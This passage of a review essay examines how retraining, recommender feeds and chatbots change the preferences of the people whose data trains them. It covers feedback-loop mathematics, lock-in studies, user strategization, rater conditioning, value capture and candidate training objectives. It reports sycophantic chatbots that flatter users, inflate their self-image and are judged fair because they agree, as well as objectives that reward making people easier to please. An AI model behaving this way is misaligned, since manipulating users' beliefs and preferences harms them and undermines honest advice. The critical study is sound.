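Suppose the signal is weak (a = 0.2), the influence is strong (b = 0.9), there is no penalty, and s = 1. Starting from a prediction of zero, successive models predict 0.2, 0.38 and 0.54, and after 22 rounds they are within 10% of their final value, 2. At that value, people watch for 2 units, exactly as predicted, but the video's quality accounts for only 0.2 of them and the model's influence for the other 1.8.

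With b = 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions are 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 and 1.63, and they keep growing. With a penalty of d = 1, they settle at 0.4. People then watch for 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the model predicts only half of the actual watch time. Its influence still accounts for 0.6 of that 0.8, or three-quarters.

| Influence b | Penalty d | Settled prediction | Actual watch time | Share due to the model |
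|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0 | Never settles | Keeps growing | Approaches 100% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 75% |

In each row that settles, the model's share of the outcome is b/(1 + d). Retraining settles whenever this ratio is below 1, so it can settle while the model still accounts for 99% of people's behaviour. The penalty reduces the influence, but only because it makes the company's predictions smaller than the true values.

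Hardt is more hopeful. He writes that if a click is 90% the platform's ranking and 10% the item's quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. This is a claim about the order of the items. If the influence is equally strong for every video, it eventually multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so better videos end up ahead of worse ones. Suppose two videos have qualities of 1 and 2, and the company wrongly starts with predictions of 6 for the worse one and 0 for the better. With a = 0.2, b = 0.9 and no penalty, the better video takes the lead after 14 rounds, and the predictions finish at 2 and 4. A feed needs only the order, so here retraining undoes the early mistake.

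The order is sure to be preserved only if the system influences every item equally. Hardt works out the general case, in which b differs between items, and notes that the settled predictions may then no longer follow the order of the signal. For example, a clip of street fights might have a quality of 1 and b = 0.9, because a prominent position makes it very hard to ignore, while a documentary has a quality of 3 and b = 0.5. The clip settles at 2 and the documentary at 1.2. The worse video stays on top however often the system is retrained. Real feeds probably look more like this, since some videos depend on autoplay and a good position much more than others do.

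In principle, a company could also use Hardt's equations to measure its own influence without an experiment, by comparing three successive versions of its model. In the runaway case, the first three models predicted 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95. The prediction rose by 0.3 and then by 0.45, and the ratio of the second rise to the first is 1.5, which is b. With a penalty, the company would also have to multiply this ratio by 1 + d to get b.

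The method fails if people's tastes also change for other reasons. Suppose people come to like the video more between the second and third versions, so the signal's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The third model then predicts 1.05, and the same calculation gives an influence of 1.83. Hardt makes this point himself. Tastes are always changing, so a company would need some way to separate natural changes from its own effect, the problem described in section 4.

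The theory leaves out changes in people's tastes, which matter most here. It defines the stable signal as something the model can't affect, so if that signal represents what people like, the model can't change their tastes. All of the model's influence is in the term b × m, which drops to zero as soon as the predictions do. On X, however, turning the ranking off did not restore people's earlier political views or their lists of followed accounts. Hardt allows the signal to drift over time and proves that the effect of the starting model still disappears with retraining. But his proof assumes the same drift whatever the starting model was. If earlier models caused some of the drift, we can no longer use the theorem to determine where retraining ends up.

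### Text written by people who use chatbots

A similar loop exists in language models, because text that chatbots write ends up in the training data for later chatbots. Researchers have warned of model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output drift away from the original data. Hardt treats human-written text as stable. If each new training set is 10% real text and 90% text from the latest model, the gap between the model and real text shrinks by a tenth each round. A modest supply of fresh human writing is therefore enough to bring the model close to real text over time.

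If developers never discard training data, the supply of real text has to keep up with the generated text. Suppose each round adds one part real text and nine parts generated text to a growing pool. The gap then shrinks so slowly that the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve it. If half of each addition is real, the total must grow fourfold.

This solution needs human writing that chatbots haven't influenced. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that such writing is becoming scarce. Developers can keep archives from before chatbots, filter out generated text, or pay people to write something new. These measures keep machine-written text out of the data, but they don't help if the writers have already taken on a chatbot's vocabulary, opinions or ways of weighing a decision.

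The most direct evidence comes from vocabulary. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies showing that words typical of language models have become more common in academic papers and in speech on podcasts. They also cite experiments in which a chatbot improved each person's story or idea but made different people's work more alike. They concede that influence on decisions is much less certain. Most studies record whether people intend to consult a chatbot or say they have, not whether they acted on its advice without checking it. Nobody has studied the full loop, in which more uniform human work trains the next model.

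Archives are also only a partial answer, because they preserve the preferences of their time. A chatbot trained only on text from 2020 would avoid the influence of chatbots but miss anything people had come to value since. This is the lock-in to initial preferences described in section 2, on the scale of a whole society. Newer text reflects what people now think, including anything chatbots have persuaded them of.

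### Does each new version make users more alike?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for this loop in real conversations. They use "lock-in" to mean that one set of beliefs becomes dominant across a whole population and alternatives dwindle. They hypothesise that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened versions, until people are confident of something false.

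They first set out a mathematical model in which users all try to estimate the same unknown number, each from their own noisy measurements. A chatbot pools the users' current estimates and reports the result. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, even though it already contains their own estimate from the round before. Users therefore count their own evidence again, and their new estimates go into the chatbot's next report.

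Suppose there are n users, the chatbot gives each user's stated belief a weight of p, and each user gives the chatbot a weight of q. If npq is greater than 1, the confidence that the users and the chatbot echo back to each other grows exponentially, while real evidence arrives at a steady rate. The group becomes certain of whatever the early measurement errors favoured, and later evidence can't change its mind. If npq is below 1, the group finds the right answer. With 100 users, lock-in occurs even if p and q are each just over 0.1.

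The theorem proves only that the group won't settle on exactly the right number, so the error could be 1% or 50%. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to discount the opinions of large groups, check facts, and use chatbots whose abilities partly come from sources other than users' beliefs. All of these make lock-in less likely.

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation with 100 agents, each played by a small language model. The agents held views on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority" that in fact summarised their own views. On all four topics the agents converged near one end of the opinion scale. But the researchers had told the agents how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The simulation shows how lock-in could happen among language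 models playing people.

The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a record of conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations by some 167,000 users over a year. They extracted the moral, political and religious concepts that people mentioned and arranged them in a tree of related ideas. Their measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts in people's messages are all unrelated and 0 if they are all the same. If new versions of the chatbot feed people's own beliefs back to them, the trend in diversity should bend downwards whenever the site switched versions. On this measure, it did at all three switches for which they had data.

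The result is weaker than it sounds. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. At the last switch between versions of GPT-3.5, most other measures of diversity showed no clear change. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually, adjusting for the user, the date, the language and other factors. Diversity fell after new versions on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two and narrowly missed significance on the main one (p = 0.07).

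A downward bend also has several possible causes. A new version may be better at coding or refuse more requests, and either could change what people ask about. Other events may have happened around the same dates. To attribute the bend to the loop, a researcher would have to compare two new versions that differ only in whether they had learned from recent users. People's messages also show only which subjects they raise, and this may have little to do with how varied their opinions are. Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and suggest that AI companies run randomised trials, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's replies, much as Piccardi and colleagues did with X.

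### Assistants that remember who their users were

A personal assistant with a memory retrains in a different sense, by updating its model of one user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) simulates what happens when everyone uses such an assistant while society's norms change.

In the simulation, a person's values are a point in a many-dimensional space, and current social norms are another point that keeps moving. At each step, a person's values shift a little at random, towards their friends' values and towards the current norms. They also move towards the assistant's model of the person, which is a running average of the person's past values, so the assistant slows changes in their values. A typical run has 1,000 people and 10,000 steps.

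For a single person without friends, Tomašev and colleagues solve the equations exactly. If norms move at a steady speed, the person trails behind them by

$$\text{lag} = \frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{k}{r}\right)\ \text{steps}$$

Here w is how quickly the person adapts from their own experience, k is how strongly the assistant pulls them towards its picture, and r is how quickly it updates that picture. With the simulation's default settings (w = 0.05, k = 0.1 and r = 0.1), the person trails changing norms by 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. An assistant that updates five times as fast reduces the lag to 24 steps. Fast updating can undo most of the delay the assistant adds, but never all of it while norms keep moving.

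The simulations show the same pattern after sudden changes in norms. People took much longer to recover when the assistant's pull was strong and its updates slow. They also kept using it, because the model assumes that people stop using an assistant when it no longer matches their values, and an outdated assistant still matches an outdated person. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and show that sycophancy deepens it by hiding any mismatch. If institutions follow public opinion, the delay also slows change in the norms themselves.

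The equations for one person nevertheless imply that the delay is temporary. If norms stop moving, the person eventually reaches them, the assistant's picture catches up, and its pull disappears. This lock-in is much milder than the permanent error in the model by Qiu and colleagues, because people here keep learning from the world at a fixed rate, while in that model their confidence eventually outweighs any new evidence.

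These results depend heavily on how the researchers defined success. A person does well in the simulation by being close to current norms, so anyone who resists a bad change in norms, with or without an assistant's help, counts as worse off. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claim and that resistance can be a moral necessity. In the model, the assistant can only pull people back and can't teach them anything or introduce them to new ideas, so the proof that a weaker pull is always better follows largely from how the model was set up. They also warn that very fast updating could make an assistant's picture of its user swing back and forth.

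### Following people or leading them

An example with invented numbers shows why retraining could help in one case and do harm in another. Suppose people support some policy at 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a chatbot argues for it at 80. Each month, people move a tenth of the way towards the chatbot's position, and nothing else affects them.

| What the company does each month | Where people end up |
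|---|---|
| Never retrains the chatbot | 80 |
| Moves the chatbot a tenth of the way towards people's current position | 60 |
| Moves it all the way to people's current position | About 44 |
| Moves it 5 points beyond people's current position | No end point; about 0.5 points higher every month |

The second and third rows support retraining. Fresh data let the chatbot adjust to people, and the faster it adjusts, the less it influences them. A chatbot that was never retrained would win everybody over. Retraining also lets it keep up with changes that have nothing to do with AI, such as an election or a new law.

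Still, people don't return to 40 in any row. By the time the chatbot has learned their position, it has already moved them, and the company's data don't record where they would have been without it. When everybody settles at 44, the chatbot's position matches theirs, and further retraining will keep it at 44. In reality, friends, news and experience would probably pull people some of the way back, as changing norms do in the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues. The remaining influence would then fade unless the chatbot kept renewing it.

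In the last row, the company trains the chatbot to go slightly further than people's views instead of copying them, as an objective based on approval might if people like to hear their opinions put more firmly. People's views move towards the chatbot's, and the next retraining sets it 5 points beyond their new position. After 20 months they have moved about 12 points, from 40 to 52. The first 4 of those points come in the first month, while the chatbot is still arguing at 80. Retraining more often doesn't help, because each round starts from where the previous one left people.

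The effect of retraining depends on what the company trains for. Training on what people write tends to make the system more like them, while training on what they reward can keep it different enough to go on changing them. A developer can do both at once. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, combined newer data with a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

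## Do users adapt in ways that protect them?

Retraining uses people's behaviour as evidence of what they want. Many users know this and deliberately change their behaviour to steer what an algorithm learns about them, for example by scrolling past a video they would enjoy because they don't want many more like it. This is called strategization. It could limit a system's influence by letting people correct a feed that doesn't match what they want. But it can only help people who notice what the system is doing and want something else.

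### Training the feed on purpose

Recommender systems usually assume that a person's reaction to a song depends only on the song. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, compare a naive user, who does whatever is most enjoyable now, with a strategic user, who picks the way of behaving that brings the most enjoyment over T recommendations:

$$\pi^{\text{strat}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(B_t, Z_t)\right]$$

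Here $Z_t$ is the recommendation at step t, $B_t$ is what the user does with it, and U is the enjoyment they get. The expected value depends on how the user thinks the algorithm turns behaviour into later recommendations. With only one recommendation, the two users behave identically.

Invented numbers can illustrate their example of a cat video. Gita would get 3 points of enjoyment from watching it. She believes that the feed will then show her only cat videos, worth 1 point each, but that if she skips it she will get a mixture worth 2 points each. With ten more videos to come, watching earns 3 + 10 = 13 points and skipping earns 20. Skipping is better whenever more than three videos follow. If Gita thinks the feed tracks only likes, she can watch the video without pressing "like" and get 3 + 20 = 23 points. The feed records different behavior in each case, although her taste is the same.

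To test whether people behave like this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people online. They analysed data from 657, after excluding people with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. The player chose songs at random, so the only systematic difference between participants was what the researchers told them.

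Half of the participants heard at the start that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half heard that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, the researchers also gave some people a message about what the algorithm would give the most weight to. The table shows the effects on behaviour in that session.

| What the researchers told participants | Compared with | Likes and dislikes | Other changes |
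|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes will count more | No message | +2.9 | None clearly significant |
| Listening time will count more | No message | −3.0 | None clearly significant |
| You will get personal recommendations | The study is about general tastes | +3.6 | 3.0 more skips within five seconds, 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls, less time on each song |

People who were told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time mattered. Some may have pressed "like" only because a researcher had mentioned it, but the message about listening time didn't mention likes, and people who received it pressed "like" and "dislike" less than people who received no message. Those who expected recommendations also made more use of controls that nobody had mentioned.

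In theory, people who adapt to get better recommendations should respond most strongly to information about the algorithm when they expect recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. They suggest that people relied on what they had learned from services such as Spotify. Such habits would also explain why people with nothing to gain adapted. The experiment shows that people's beliefs about an algorithm change what they do, but it is weaker evidence that they calculate as Gita does.

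### Why people do it, and what the company sees

After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% as clearly describing strategizing, 28% as not describing it, and the rest as unclear. The 47% is a rough figure, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The question also gave examples of strategizing, which may have prompted people to claim it.

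Some participants wanted to help the algorithm. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. Others tried to hide things from it by using private browsing for embarrassing searches, keeping separate accounts for links from friends, or refusing to like a song they enjoyed in case the service filled their feed with similar artists. Several disliked being pigeonholed, and one explained that "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow", which is an objection to the static-preference assumption.

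Likes given for these reasons can mislead a company that treats every like as a sign of enjoyment. Suppose people using a music service's old ranking press "like" 20 times a week, always for songs they enjoy. Under a new ranking, they press "like" on only 15 songs they enjoy, plus 10 mediocre ones to bring back a genre that has vanished from their recommendations. The company sees likes rise by 25% and releases the worse ranking. Cen and colleagues warn of this kind of mistake. They also note that helping and hiding distort the records in different ways, so a company can't apply a single correction.

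Strategization also makes it harder for researchers to measure preference shifts. The forecasting method that Carroll and colleagues tested infers preferences by assuming that people tend to choose what they like best. If Gita stops clicking on cat videos because she has learned that her feed overreacts to clicks, the method would show a shift in her preferences when only her behaviour had changed.

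It remains unclear whether strategizing helps the people who do it. Cen and colleagues leave this question to future work, and their experiment couldn't answer it because the songs were random regardless of what people pressed. In principle, users who understand the algorithm can get a better feed, while those who misunderstand it give up songs they like without any benefit. Cen and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which users exaggerate how far their tastes differ from other groups', with particular effects on minorities. Even successful strategizing takes effort, and it mostly protects people against problems they can anticipate, such as repetition and embarrassment, rather than gradual changes they don't anticipate, such as a shift in their views on a war.

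### Raters who learn to fit the model

Paid raters adapt too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they favoured. The paper's own experiments test whether a developer can instead get raters to answer as a preference model assumes.

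Participants compared two short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers considered several rules people might use to choose between the paths. Under the partial-return rule, people compare the points earned on the paths they see. Under the regret rule, they compare how far each path falls short of the best possible play. Both rules use the Bradley–Terry formula, with different scores.

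Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, for −1 point. Path B goes three moves in the right direction, for −3 points. Partial return favours A by 2 points and predicts that 88% of people will choose it. But A leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the destination and B leaves it 7 away, so the best possible final total is 36 points after A and 40 after B. Regret favours B by 4 points and predicts that 98% will choose it. A developer who trains with one rule on answers from people using the other will misinterpret their preferences.

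The researchers tried several ways to move people towards a chosen rule.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Answers closer to partial return? | Answers closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's score | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to work out the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught this in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | Slightly, but not significantly |

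Displaying the scores had an effect even though nobody told participants to use them. In the last row, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking another group which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers towards partial return, while asking about "better decision-making" had a smaller effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to move people towards a third rule moved them significantly towards regret instead, so the effect of wording is hard to predict.

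Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not the underlying reward. That claim is sound for this game because the researchers taught participants how many points everything was worth. The experiment didn't involve participants' own tastes, so it couldn't have detected a change in them. Researchers still need to test whether training people to judge advice by a certain rule would also change what they want from advice.

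In most of the comparisons, systems trained on the influenced answers learned near-optimal play more often. Yet the same method makes it harder to check a preference model. A close match between the model's predictions and people's answers would normally suggest that the model describes people well. If developers have trained the raters to match the model, the match may only reflect that training. Ordinary chatbot training mostly uses judgments of single replies, where these rules make little difference, so the findings matter more for training on long conversations. But raters could presumably learn to follow other rules too.

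### When the measure becomes the goal

The participants in these experiments followed a scoring rule for the length of a study. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people also adopt simple measures as their own goals. In his account, a person whose values are rich, subtle or still developing enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate their reasoning about what to do.

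Nguyen's opening example is a holiday in Europe that a relative took with two friends who wore Fitbits, which are step-counting wristbands. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily targets. Nguyen guesses that they followed the step count because it was clearer than any competing consideration, without ever deciding that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

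Nguyen has better evidence from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Espeland and Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants often compared their missions and thought about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most aimed for the highest-ranked school they could get into. Nguyen distinguishes these applicants from the schools' administrators, who had to pursue the ranking, whatever their own values, because donations and applications depended on it. Some applicants were responding to employers who cared about rankings, but Espeland and Sauder found that most seemed to care about the rankings themselves.

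A measure can capture people without their knowing it. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her papers by how often others cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the measure changes how she applies her values but not how she describes them. A survey of stated values, like those in many of the chatbot trials, would not detect this change.

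The obvious objection is that people often use such measures knowingly. They buy a Fitbit because they want to walk more and know a score will motivate them. This arguably gives them more control over their lives by helping them do what they had already decided to do. Nguyen accepts that value capture is often voluntary and is undecided about whether it reduces autonomy. He thinks the harm comes from the borrowed values themselves, which institutions design to be easy to count and compare across many people.

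Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people learn what to value by trying out goals and noticing whether they feel absorbed or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, which made him miserable. He enjoyed it once he began looking for elegant climbs instead. Someone who takes a measure exactly as given skips this adjustment, so the measure is likely to suit them less well, even if they chose it freely.

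This reply applies only to people who stop adjusting. Nguyen says that using a step count as a tool, and checking after a few months whether it has made you healthier or happier, is not value capture. The disagreement therefore depends on how many people who knowingly adopt a measure keep checking whether it helps them. Nguyen says he has heard many people describe putting on a Fitbit for their health and finding years later that they had forgotten that aim. These accounts are suggestive but don't show how common this is. He also grants that value capture can be worthwhile despite its harms. Someone who would otherwise never exercise may do better with a crude target than with a subtle value they never act on.

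In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says value capture can also happen near "a technology". For AI systems, the argument applies mainly to measures that users can see. A feed's prediction of watch time is hidden, so nobody can adopt it as a goal. Counts of likes and followers are public, and someone who starts posting for likes supplies the kind of activity that an engagement ranking rewards. The company's records might not distinguish this person from someone who uses likes strategically to get a better feed. Unlike the strategic user, who can stop when the feed improves, the captured user has no separate goal to check the likes against.

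### Do people notice flattery, and do they mind?

Users can easily notice when they are shown too many cat videos, but flattery is harder to notice. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports on a preprint with three experiments in which sycophantic chatbots raised people's opinions of themselves on a range of desirable traits. Participants saw these chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also described an agreeable chatbot as fair.

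If people judge a chatbot's bias by whether it agrees with them, their efforts to correct it may make things worse. A user who presses thumbs-down to discourage bias would press it for frank replies they disagree with, and training on those ratings would make the chatbot more flattering.

People may also recognise that a challenging chatbot is useful and still prefer an agreeable one. Hall and Hart tested this in a 2026 *Computers in Human Behavior* study. Lee (2026) describes the study in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), on a Korean blog whose posts are written with AI, according to the blog. The 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with default settings.

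People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and engagement.

The result for the default chatbot adds to the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, who compared a sycophantic chatbot with one whose validating language they had removed. If ordinary chatbots behave like the sycophantic one, the effects in that trial may be closer to those of real products than the comparison suggested. But Lee reports only the direction of the differences, not their sizes, and two chatbots can appear to have similar effects when a study is too small to detect a difference.

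It is also uncertain how much participants learned. They reported how much they felt they had learned, but nobody tested whether they made better decisions about their relationships. Their longer messages could mean that they were thinking harder or that they were defending themselves against a chatbot that kept disagreeing. Each person had one conversation about one kind of problem, so the challenging chatbot might become more popular or more irritating over time.

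Still, the preference for agreement fits other evidence, including the finding in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that 54.6% of people picked the sycophantic chatbot. Some users also act on chatbots' advice. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, in which 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those 449 people, 17.8%, or about 80, said they had followed its advice on a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey doesn't show whether the chatbots had merely agreed with decisions these people had already made.

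### Warnings and settings

A warning about flattery might help people who can't spot it on their own. The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that people trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but were no less influenced by it. They didn't test a warning about flattery, which might work better than an "AI" label or might make people distrust frank replies as well.

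In the music experiment, one sentence about likes was enough to change people's behaviour, but that sentence told them which button mattered. To act on a warning about flattery, people would have to change how they ask. Lee suggests asking for the strongest counterargument first, or listing the options without revealing which one you favour. Hiding your opinion should help when the chatbot bases its answer on the user's stated view, as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues did on politics. It is harder to do when asking about a quarrel, because the way someone tells the story usually shows whose side they are on. Lee offers these suggestions as working rules, and they haven't been tested.

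Settings could change the chatbot's behavior directly. Lee also describes a simulation by De la Rosa and Madisetti, who tested eight AI models in 1,280 conversations with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs to please the user cut replies that affirmed the delusions by 73.8%, and adding a step in which the model checked its own answer raised the reduction to 77%. No real users took part, so the simulation shows that an instruction can change a chatbot's replies, but not whether the change would help people.

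The benefit also depends on whether the setting is on by default. Suppose it removes 73.8% of flattering replies and everyone uses the chatbot equally. If it is off by default and one user in ten switches it on, flattering replies fall by about 7% overall. If the company turns it on by default and one user in ten switches it off, they fall by about 66%. This difference would matter most for people who hold a delusion, since they have little reason to look for a setting that makes the chatbot less likely to agree with them.

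Changing a setting can also come too late to undo earlier effects. People on X who turned the ranking off still followed the accounts it had led them to follow. Similarly, someone who turned off a chatbot's flattery after a year would get franker replies but would still live with the decisions they had made during that year.

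## Would a better model of preferences or wellbeing avoid the problem?

Developers could change the training objective rather than rely on warnings and settings, which leave users to protect themselves from it. The new objective could account for preferences that change, limit how much the system may influence people, or aim at users' wellbeing instead of their approval.

### Eight objectives and one man's savings

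Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose user's preferences can change. Section 2 described a few of them using the example of Bob and the conspiracy content. A new example, with invented numbers, shows how all eight differ.

In January, Hugo asks an AI assistant to help him save for a deposit on a flat. Left to himself, he would lose interest after three months and want holidays and restaurant meals instead. The assistant can coach him to save, suggest treats or do nothing. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose it picks one policy in January and sticks to it all year. Coaching keeps Hugo a saver for all twelve months, while treats turn him into a spender from February. The two versions of Hugo score a month of each policy differently:

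| | Coaching | Nothing | Treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo as a saver | +2 | 0 | −3 |
| Hugo as a spender | −1 | 0 | +3 |

No policy is best by both rows, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. An objective has to settle whose scores count.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Where it fails | Policy for Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each month's score from Hugo as he is that month | Rewards making people easier to please | Treats |
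| Final reward | Every month's score from Hugo as he ends up | Ignores what he wanted earlier, so influence costs nothing | Treats |
| Initial reward | Every month's score from Hugo as he began | Locks in old preferences, and can push him into a life he dislikes | Coaching |
| Natural-shift reward | Each month's score from Hugo as he would have been without the system | Can't help him do better than he would have alone, and can still reward influence | Treats |
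| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave his preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Rules out good influence along with bad | Nothing |
| Myopic reward | The current month's score only | Makes the system less capable, and still allows clickbait | Coaching |
| Privileged reward | Every month's score from one version of Hugo that somebody has declared the right one | Somebody has to choose the version | Depends on the choice |
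| ParetoUD | The best policy that no version of Hugo rates below doing nothing | One dissenting version can veto any help | Nothing |

Under real-time reward, coaching earns 24 points over the year. Treats lose 3 points in January and then earn 3 in each of the other eleven months, for a total of 30. Final reward gives treats 36, because Hugo ends the year as a spender and approves of the January treats too. Natural-shift reward also favours treats, because Hugo was going to lose interest anyway. It uses the saver's scores for three months and the spender's for nine, which gives treats 18 points and coaching −3.

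Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, and "Pareto" means that the system also passes over any policy it could improve on for one version of the person without making another worse off. Coaching fails the desirability test because the spender would score a year of it at −12, and treats fail because the saver would score them at −36. If the spender were indifferent to coaching, scoring it 0 instead of −1, ParetoUD would choose it.

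In this example the assistant already has a perfect model of Hugo, including what each version of him wants and how each policy changes him. Carroll and colleagues make the same assumption throughout, so their result doesn't come from poor measurement. With a more accurate preference model, a developer would know what the January Hugo and the July Hugo want, but not which one to serve.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often best. If ParetoUD permits a system only to do nothing, they suggest asking whether anyone should build it. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing satisfies ParetoUD by construction, so in real cases ParetoUD would probably recommend it most of the time. It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a chatbot, since refusing to give advice may also affect the person who asked.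 Carroll and colleagues admit that this baseline is hard to define in practice.

Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. An objective that failed only rarely could still be a large improvement on thumbs ratings. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, in ways most of us find acceptable, without a general theory of whose wishes count.

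### A person who wants two things at once

In the story, Hugo is first a saver and then a spender. Kanwal and Tran think real people are rarely that simple. They describe preferences as having layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's sense of who they are, and broad values. Hugo may want both the flat and the holiday on the same evening in March.

They propose that a system should not increase the conflict between layers beyond a set tolerance. One way to measure conflict is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two layers would lead to the same actions equally often and 1 when they would lead to entirely different actions. If Hugo's short-term wants would lead him to choose a treat 90% of the time and his long-term commitment would lead him to choose it 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.53.

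The divergence falls to 0.01 if an assistant helps him resist temptation, so that his wants would lead him to choose a treat only 20% of the time. It falls by the same amount if an assistant wears down his commitment until it would lead him to choose a treat 80% of the time. Kanwal and Tran clearly intend the first, since they write about bringing choices into line with deeper commitments, but both get the same score under their formula. A layered model describes the conflict better than a single score does, but it still needs a rule for which layer should change.

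### Capping how far a system may move people

Kanwal and Tran accept that any system people use regularly will change them, so they would limit the change. Their bounded-influence proposal compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with their expected preferences under a baseline policy, π₀:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

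Here $\theta_t$ stands for the person's preferences at time t, and d is some measure of distance. The system must keep within two limits, a total budget B and a limit for each step, $\delta_{\max}$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}\ \text{for every } t$$

Suppose someone's inclination to consult a chatbot before a friend stays at 30 on a scale of 0 to 100 under the baseline. A company sets a budget of 60 over ten weeks and a limit of 10 in any week.

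| What the chatbot does | Largest gap | Sum of gaps | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the person to 40 in the first week and keeps them there | 10 | 100 | No, over budget |
| Moves them one point a week, reaching 40 in the tenth | 10 | 55 | Yes |
| Moves them to 55 for one week, after which they return to 30 | 25 | 25 | No, over the weekly limit |

The budget penalises lasting changes because a gap counts again every week until it closes. The weekly limit works less well. Kanwal and Tran want it to control the speed of change, but as written it caps the person's distance from the baseline, so the first chatbot stays within it despite using all 10 points in a week. To limit speed, it would have to compare this week's gap with last week's. The permitted chatbot also leaves the person in the same place as the first one.

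The baseline matters more than either limit. If Hugo's assistant did nothing, he would be a saver until the end of March and a spender afterwards. Compared with this baseline, treats change him in only two months, February and March, while coaching changes him in nine. A limit of five months would allow the treats and forbid the coaching he asked for. If the baseline is instead the year he asked for, in which he stays a saver, coaching changes him in no months and treats change him in eleven.

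Kanwal and Tran don't settle on one baseline or say who should set it. They suggest minimal intervention for some uses and a human tutor for education, where a good teacher also changes what students want. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's current path already involves addiction, discrimination or violence. A developer that set its own baseline could choose one that lets small changes add up. If it compared each new chatbot with the previous version, ten releases that each moved people 5 points in the same direction would all pass a limit of 10, but users would end up 50 points from where they began.

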